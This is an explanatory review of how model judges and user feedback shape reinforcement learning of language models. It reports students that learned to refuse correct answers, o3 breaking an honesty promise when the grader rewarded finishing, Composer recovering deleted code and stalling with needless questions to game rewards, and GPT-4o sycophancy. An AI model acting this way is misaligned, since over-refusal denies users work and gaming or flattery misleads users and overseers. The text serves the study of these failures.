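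| Of the 12 training answers, number rejected | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The students refused to answer some questions about capitals even when the grader rejected none of the 12 answers, because a strict grader makes a student more cautious in general. In a milder version, the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did. With this grader, Llama refused 5 per cent of the questions about capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90 per cent when all 12 were rejected.

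The students also exaggerated differences in how strictly a judge treated different topics, until they were close to following a rule. A strict OLMo judge rejected 84 per cent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day states. The student it trained refused 89 per cent of questions about former states and 5 per cent of those about present-day states.

Besides questions about capitals, models trained with the strict judges refused many questions about which country something was in, as a test on 2,569 new questions showed. Llama trained this way refused 83 per cent of the country questions it had reliably answered before training, compared with 42 per cent after training with equally strict random rejections and 3 per cent after training with the answer key.

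Overall scores can hide such a loss. Two of the four judges, with thresholds set to accept as many answers as the answer key, were used to train Llama students. On new questions, these students earned nearly as much reward as students of the most lenient judges and gave a third as many wrong answers. But they refused to answer many questions about the capitals of former states, on average 42 per cent with one judge and 38 per cent with the other. Single runs ranged from 10 to 68 per cent, so the size of the effect at this setting is uncertain.

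### What else passes from the judge to the student

The judge's verdicts on individual answers had little effect on how its student, the model trained with that judge, answered new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the student had memorised those answers. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

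Correct verdicts did not carry over much better. Yue and Vance compared the trained students with untrained ones that sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained on the questions where those answers agreed least. On a 100-point scale, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it. Training with the answer key corrected only about one new answer in a hundred. Training mostly taught the students to recognise their own uncertainty in one attempt instead of 32.

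The form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long wrong answers, the students wrote longer answers to those questions in all eight runs. This helps explain why the policies in Zhou's and Wang's experiments could fool judges on new problems. A policy can reuse the style of a worked solution, but a trivia answer of a few words has little style to reuse. Yue and Vance also penalised drift from the untrained model, which Wang did not. Without that penalty, Yue and Vance's students changed far more.

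A judge's preference for length or neat formatting is therefore more dangerous in training than scattered factual mistakes. Mistakes about a recognisable kind of question are also dangerous. For example, a strict judge that marked down correct explanations of low ferritin might train a medical assistant to avoid the subject.

### A jury, and the student's own vote

A jury of five judges did not prevent the loss of former-state capitals. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the members tended to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. The jury's threshold was set to accept 35 per cent of answers. It rejected 11 of the 12 training answers for one student and 10 of the 12 for the other, and the students then refused to name 85 and 95 per cent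 of the capitals. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two and four of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

A grader that needs neither a judge nor an answer key was more successful. Before training, the student model answers each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agree, that answer is treated as correct. If not, only "I don't know" earns a reward. This method takes 24,000 short answers, whereas a judge may have to give as many as 30,720 verdicts in each run.

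The table compares the rewards on PopQA, the dataset with the capitals. The scores are based on new questions and their true answers. A score of 100 means every answer was right, and always abstaining would score 50.

| Source of the training reward | Qwen's score | Llama's score | Capitals Qwen refused | Capitals Llama refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
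| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge with a reference answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 70.4 | 74.3 | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |
| Student's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |

Across three datasets and both students, students rewarded by their own vote scored only 0.2 points below those rewarded by the answer key. The method failed in one of the six cases, Qwen on the TriviaQA dataset, because Qwen was overconfident. Its answers there were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 votes agreed, so a threshold of 20 rewarded many wrong answers. A threshold of 27 fixed this, but a developer needs some labelled questions to find the right setting.

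A better-informed grader still helped where one was available. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher than the students' own vote on average, and the Qwen judge with a reference answer scored 3.1 points higher. The students lost none of the capitals with either grader.

A student can also learn to refuse to answer if the answer key rejects too many correct answers. On the NQ-open dataset, the key required a match with a short reference answer and rejected 37 to 39 per cent of correct answers. These rejections affected all kinds of question, and in four of six Qwen runs the student ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

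The experiments used low-rank training on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with further runs on three smaller models, and the answers were a few words long. Yue and Vance wrote the list of capitals by hand after noticing the problem. It is not known whether a judge's doubts spread in the same way through long answers. One attempt with a different refusal task could not settle the question because the judges' rejections did not cluster in any category.

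The results suggest that a developer can check a judge inexpensively before training by having it grade answers that the model gives consistently, or a sample of answers that people have confirmed, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. Students trained with judges that rejected at most two of the 12 training answers lost no more than 12 per cent of the capitals, while those whose judges rejected seven or more lost 28 to 98 per cent.

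### Learning what the grader wants

A policy can exploit a judge without any concept of a judge. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of reward hacking in which a program learned to spin a boat in circles for points. Reward-seeking, by contrast, means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. A reward-seeking model may behave well, for instance by not faking a test result because it expects the grader to notice.

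Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. A difference in behaviour between the copies then shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

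The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

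| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

For coding tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured such differences in log-odds to avoid compressing them near 0 or 100 per cent. On that scale, the difference here grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version already broke the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the main change came from learning that the grader valued honesty. The model could evidently keep its promise, but whether it did depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

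The late version also sided more with the grader on coding style, such as the choice of quotation marks. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

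These results concern coding and related tasks, and the documents described an automated grader of code. They show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but not that a model judge has a stronger effect than a test or an answer key. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

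One remedy is to train on cases where the grader's preferences differ from the developer's intentions. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly earns as much reward as one that shares the developer's aims. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it does not learn to cheat against instructions. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that this helps but can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

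In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training (*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Apollo Research, 2026). The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in one environment out of 100 is reinforced in only a small part of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of it. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

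A developer might be able to forecast some failures before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses equations from population genetics, in which the spread of a behaviour depends on how common it is at the start and how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 shows a bad habit, and each training step adds 0.05 to the log-odds of the habit because the judge overrates it. Half of the answers would show the habit after about 138 steps. If it began in 1 answer in 10,000, reaching half would take only about 46 more steps.

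The equation for the reward itself is

rate of increase in the reward = κη × standard deviation of the rewards within a group

where κη is a constant that the Beam team estimated from a single run. Predictions from this equation had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. With the same constant and measurements taken before training, the equation for behaviours predicted whether different rewards would make a misbehaviour more or less common. A developer could use such a forecast to correct a judge in advance, although it cannot cover a behaviour that never appears in the starting model's answers.

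## Evidence from products in use

Most of the experiments so far ended with a test on a fixed set of questions. A company with a product can also release the model, see where it fails with real users, and use those failures in the next round of training.

Suppose a clinic's online assistant sometimes tells patients that their ferritin is normal before it has fetched the result. The company finds a few of these conversations in its logs and turns them into test cases. A model writes several hundred similar tasks with other blood tests and patients, and the company trains a candidate model on them. A model judge grades the candidate's answers against a rubric, and staff try the candidate by hand. The company then randomly gives some users the new model and others the old one (an A/B test) and compares how the two groups behave. If the new model does better, the company gives it to everyone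 and uses its failures to start the next round.

The A/B test can measure only what the company observes, such as a thumbs-up or another message. It doesn't show whether a patient understood the result.

### Composer 2.5: correcting one step in a long task

Cursor trains its own model, Composer, to run the agent built into its programming editor. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the version Cursor released in May 2026. Both this version and its predecessor, Composer 2, started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, so a change of base model cannot explain the differences between them.

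One attempt at a programming task can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single reward for the whole attempt contains little information about any one step. Suppose the agent makes 300 tool calls, one of them to a tool that does not exist. It gets a "Tool not found" error, tries something else and finishes the task. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so this success would make the mistaken call slightly more likely, along with the 299 good ones.

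Cursor added a correction for only the faulty step. It inserts a short hint into the text just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model assigns a lower probability to the unavailable tool and a higher one to a valid tool. Cursor then trains the model to match these probabilities without the hint on that turn. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole attempt.

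This is a form of the self-distillation that Zhao and colleagues tested. The hint is less risky here than a full solution would be, because the agent's instructions normally include the list of tools.

Cursor also used the method to improve coding style and communication. A program can detect a call to a missing tool, but deciding that an explanation is confusing takes judgement. Cursor does not say whether people or a model found those faults and wrote the hints, and it published no comparison of results with and without the method.

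### Tasks made by deleting code

During reinforcement learning, Composer began to solve most of its training problems, which left it little to learn from them. Cursor therefore selected harder tasks and created new ones as training went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

To create one kind of task, an agent takes a working program with a large set of tests and deletes a feature while keeping the rest working. In a clinic's booking program, for example, it might remove the code that sends reminders, so that the reminder tests fail but the booking tests still pass. Composer then has to write the feature again. The tests provide a verifiable reward, so the task needs no model judge, and the original program shows that a solution exists.

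But the deletion can leave traces. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover file from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function, which shows what inputs the function takes. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs run, to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library. These shortcuts earned the reward because it depended only on whether the program passed its tests.

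Cursor found both shortcuts with monitoring agents. A human programmer might reasonably search old files too, but when a customer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted version to find. Training that rewards the search may therefore raise scores more than it improves the model's ability to write software. Cursor does not report how often the shortcuts occurred or how much they affected the model.

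Outside tests suggest that Composer 2.5 is fast and cheap. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Composer 2.5 took 6.7 minutes per task, compared with 8.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 at a medium setting in Anthropic's coding tool. Composer cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. These figures don't show how much the hints or the synthetic tasks contributed.

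### A benchmark from developers' own work

Cursor built CursorBench, a benchmark for comparing candidate models, from its engineers' real sessions with coding agents. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) explains why Cursor did not rely on public benchmarks. Many consist of isolated bug fixes with long descriptions that leave little to interpret. Their solutions are also public, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on one of them, SWE-bench Verified, after finding that leading models could reproduce its solutions from memory.

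The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Its description is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, a developer reports that a program announced failure after three attempts, even though the second and third had succeeded. To find the cause, the agent has to use both the code and the program's logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in a tool that translates the code before it runs.

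Cursor tests other qualities separately, such as whether the agent follows instructions, handles interruptions and leaves code alone when the user only asked a question. Its staff choose examples that bring out each behaviour and write rubrics to grade them.

It also turns some of these qualities into rewards. Composer 2 lost reward for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished, for example. When the model began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the command line, Cursor added rewards to discourage this. Another penalty limits the effort the model spends:

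penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, the first 3 units of effort reduce the score by 2 points, the next 5 by another 2, and the next 7 by another 2. Extra effort therefore reduces the score more on an easy task than late in a long one, where users mind it less.

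Composer 2 scored well on the company's own benchmark. The table gives percentages from Cursor's runs.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting model | 36.0 | 65.1 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench and 9 points higher on the public benchmark. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on the public benchmark, almost the same as Composer 2's, so even the 9-point gain may partly reflect the software in which Cursor ran the model.

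The large gain on CursorBench may show that training on realistic tasks worked as intended. But Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor used the benchmark throughout training. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to that test, as happened when Ding and colleagues' agents used AIME 2024 for feedback. Cursor reduces this risk by regularly adding new tasks, but they still come from its own engineers, who may work differently from its customers.

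### Rewards from live sessions

In a simulated task, a programmer can be harder to reproduce than the computer they use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained Composer on its users' reactions instead. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs CursorBench and other tests, and releases the new version if nothing has become much worse.

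The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the model that produced the sessions is almost the same as the one in training, which keeps the training on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These measures reflect what programmers want more closely than a benchmark score does, although users may also keep an edit because they haven't noticed its bug. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

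Composer also learned to exploit how Cursor calculated rewards. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In a subtler case, Composer deferred risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Suppose an edit has a 40 per cent chance of earning +1 and a 60 per cent chance of earning −1. Its expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question, which earns 0, scores higher even when the request is clear. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

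Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because users trying to get work done will notice it. This depends on users disliking the behaviour that earns the reward. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a needless question will probably be annoyed, but users may be less likely to object to an answer that flatters them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

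On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

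The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, users' saved memories and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that each pass on their own can fail in combination, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.12. The frank answer still leads by 0.18 with any one change, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training starts to favour it.

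Thumbs-up ratings could reward bad answers. For example, a user who would rather not see a doctor may give a thumbs-up to an answer that dismisses a low ferritin of 9. Thumbs-down ratings are still useful, since a user who gives one has often found a real fault.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, but no test for sycophancy was part of the release process |
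| A/B test with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk before. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' vague doubts and the favourable figures, and it released the model. After monitoring the model for two days, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the earlier version.

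A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because users did like the answers and a larger sample would have confirmed this with more confidence. People's reactions can therefore be biased in the same way as a judge's labels. The expert testers noticed something that did not show up in the user ratings, although the testers could not measure it.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, run a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to hands-on testing. It had already promised in the first post to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

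OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain than its account of the events, because OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and neither post reports a version of the model trained without the thumbs reward.

### Offline scores and live behaviour

Two reports from Meta compare a reward model's scores with what users later did. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a "Love" reaction. Only about 1 answer in 1,000 received one, so the team raised the share to 10 per cent in the million examples used to train the model.

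To test the predictions, the team scored ten chatbot versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Across versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during the A/B test. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower figure would make the score useful for choosing between candidates.

Meta had not trained those ten versions to earn hearts. The team then used the score as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. It gave each resulting model at least a million live prompts.

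| Weight on hearts in training | Change in live hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The score again predicted the direction of the live result, but the answers also changed in other ways. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models therefore said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, which made it a worse assistant.

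Even the 28 per cent rise is small in absolute terms, from 1.00 to 1.28 hearts per 1,000 answers. The confidence interval for the 9.7 per cent rise is wide, from under 1 per cent to nearly 19 per cent, and was calculated as if every prompt were independent. If some users sent many prompts, the real uncertainty is larger.

Hearts were also a poor guide to whether people would keep using the chatbot. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of answers with hearts was associated with only 8 per cent higher odds of returning in the second week. This was a correlation, so the hearts may just have identified people who already liked the product.

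The second report, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes almost the whole product cycle across 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, Meta sampled recent conversations, removed private or unsafe material and had annotators compare answers. It trained reward models on these comparisons. Several language models then wrote candidate answers to users' messages, and Meta fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers. Further preference training and reinforcement learning followed.

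Before a release, the team compared each candidate with the previous version, using the reward models to assess overall preference and model judges to check for specific faults, such as preachy answers and needless refusals. It then ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10 per cent of users in each group. Seven of the eight versions released after the product's launch increased engagement. Version 14, for example, raised one of the two engagement measures by 8.8 per cent and the other by 11.2 per cent.

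Version 12 was the exception. On users' prompts, the reward model rated the new version's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. In the live test, one measure of engagement hardly moved and the other fell by 2.9 per cent. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, the reward model rated the new answers higher in only 43.7 per cent of comparisons.

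Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent, treat anything above 65 as a warning, and look for large differences between the two sets of prompts. The next three versions did better. But the limit is based mainly on one failure, and a higher win rate might be acceptable with a better reward model.

The reward models also seem to have overestimated smaller improvements. Before the launch, they scored each new version higher 53.6 to 57.6 per cent of the time, while people who compared the answers preferred it 50.2 to 52.5 per cent of the time.

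Both reports tested scalar reward models trained on human comparisons or reactions, so they do not show how well scores from a judge that writes out its reasoning would predict live behaviour.

### Two specialist products

A company that serves lawyers or accountants may have fewer users than Meta, but it can ask experts to compare answers. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes Thomson-1.0, which Thomson Reuters built from two open Qwen models and released in 2026 for work in law, tax and journalism. The final training run for the larger version cost less than $450,000, but development as a whole cost about $40 million.

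The team had models rephrase text for an extra stage of pretraining. It also generated preference pairs in two stages, one for the content of answers and one for agents' work with tools and long documents. It used a written constitution to guide part of the preference training and to supply some of the later rewards. Other rewards covered research reports and accurate citations. The team used open models as judges, and for evaluation it used a judge that assesses an answer's quality on separate criteria.

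The larger Thomson model improved on its starting model in most areas:

| Area | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 80.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| All benchmarks | 73.0 | 78.5 |

The long-document and political-neutrality benchmarks account for about half of the overall gain, although they are only 2 of the 24 benchmarks in the average. Factual accuracy fell by 2.5 points and a measure of robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3, although Chen and colleagues call coding the only area with mild forgetting.

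In a blind study of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson's answers 54 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 33 per cent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On legal questions, the figures were 57 and 33 per cent. However, Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals searched the web. The study compared products as customers might buy them, so it can't show how much of the preference came from training.

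ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, has built a system that automatically turns an AI agent's failures into training tasks. Esakkiraja (2026) presented it in *AutoSynthData* on 2 October. According to an AI-written summary in SnipVote's *ServiceNow CoreAI builds AutoSynthData to turn agent failures into training tasks* (2026), the system uses the agent's failures and a stronger model's successful attempts to generate new tasks for the same business software, each with a check that verifies the result.

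Suppose an agent closes a support request without telling the customer, while the stronger model messages the customer before closing it. The system could then generate similar requests and check that each customer received a message. Working from failures concentrates training on what the agent cannot yet do. But if the stronger model fails too, the agent has no successful attempt to learn from, so the hardest problems may still need a person.

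### Limits of company accounts

Random assignment makes an A/B test good evidence that a release changed users' behaviour. But the test compares complete models, not single changes. To measure the effects of three changes, alone and in every combination, a company would need eight versions. With 10 per cent of users in each group, as in Meta's tests, the experiment would involve 80 per cent of users. Testing the changes one at a time requires fewer versions, but it can miss the kind of combined effect that OpenAI described.

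Some accounts have no control group. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 compares finished models on benchmarks and reports no live test of the hints or the synthetic tasks. Meta shows engagement rising over many months, but Nie and colleagues acknowledge that model updates do not explain all of the rise.

The choice of metric can also change the result. One of Meta's two measures, engagement depth, is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all:

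depth = total use / number of people with any use

Suppose 50 people in the control group use the product 500 times in a week, a depth of 10 uses per person. In the test group, ten people who would each have used it twice don't use it at all because of the new model. The other 40 use it 480 times, so depth rises by 20 per cent although total use has fallen. Meta's other measure, breadth, would probably show this drop, because it measures how regularly everyone in the group used the product. A character can keep someone talking without doing them any good, so neither measure shows whether people benefited from the conversations.

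Most of these measurements also cover a short period. Meta's tests last a week, and Cursor usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of an edit. A fault in a program or a habit of relying on flattering advice may take much longer to appear. A company could study such effects by keeping a small random group on the old model for several months and comparing outcomes chosen in advance. For the clinic's assistant, one outcome would be the share of patients with low ferritin for whom a doctor later found the cause.
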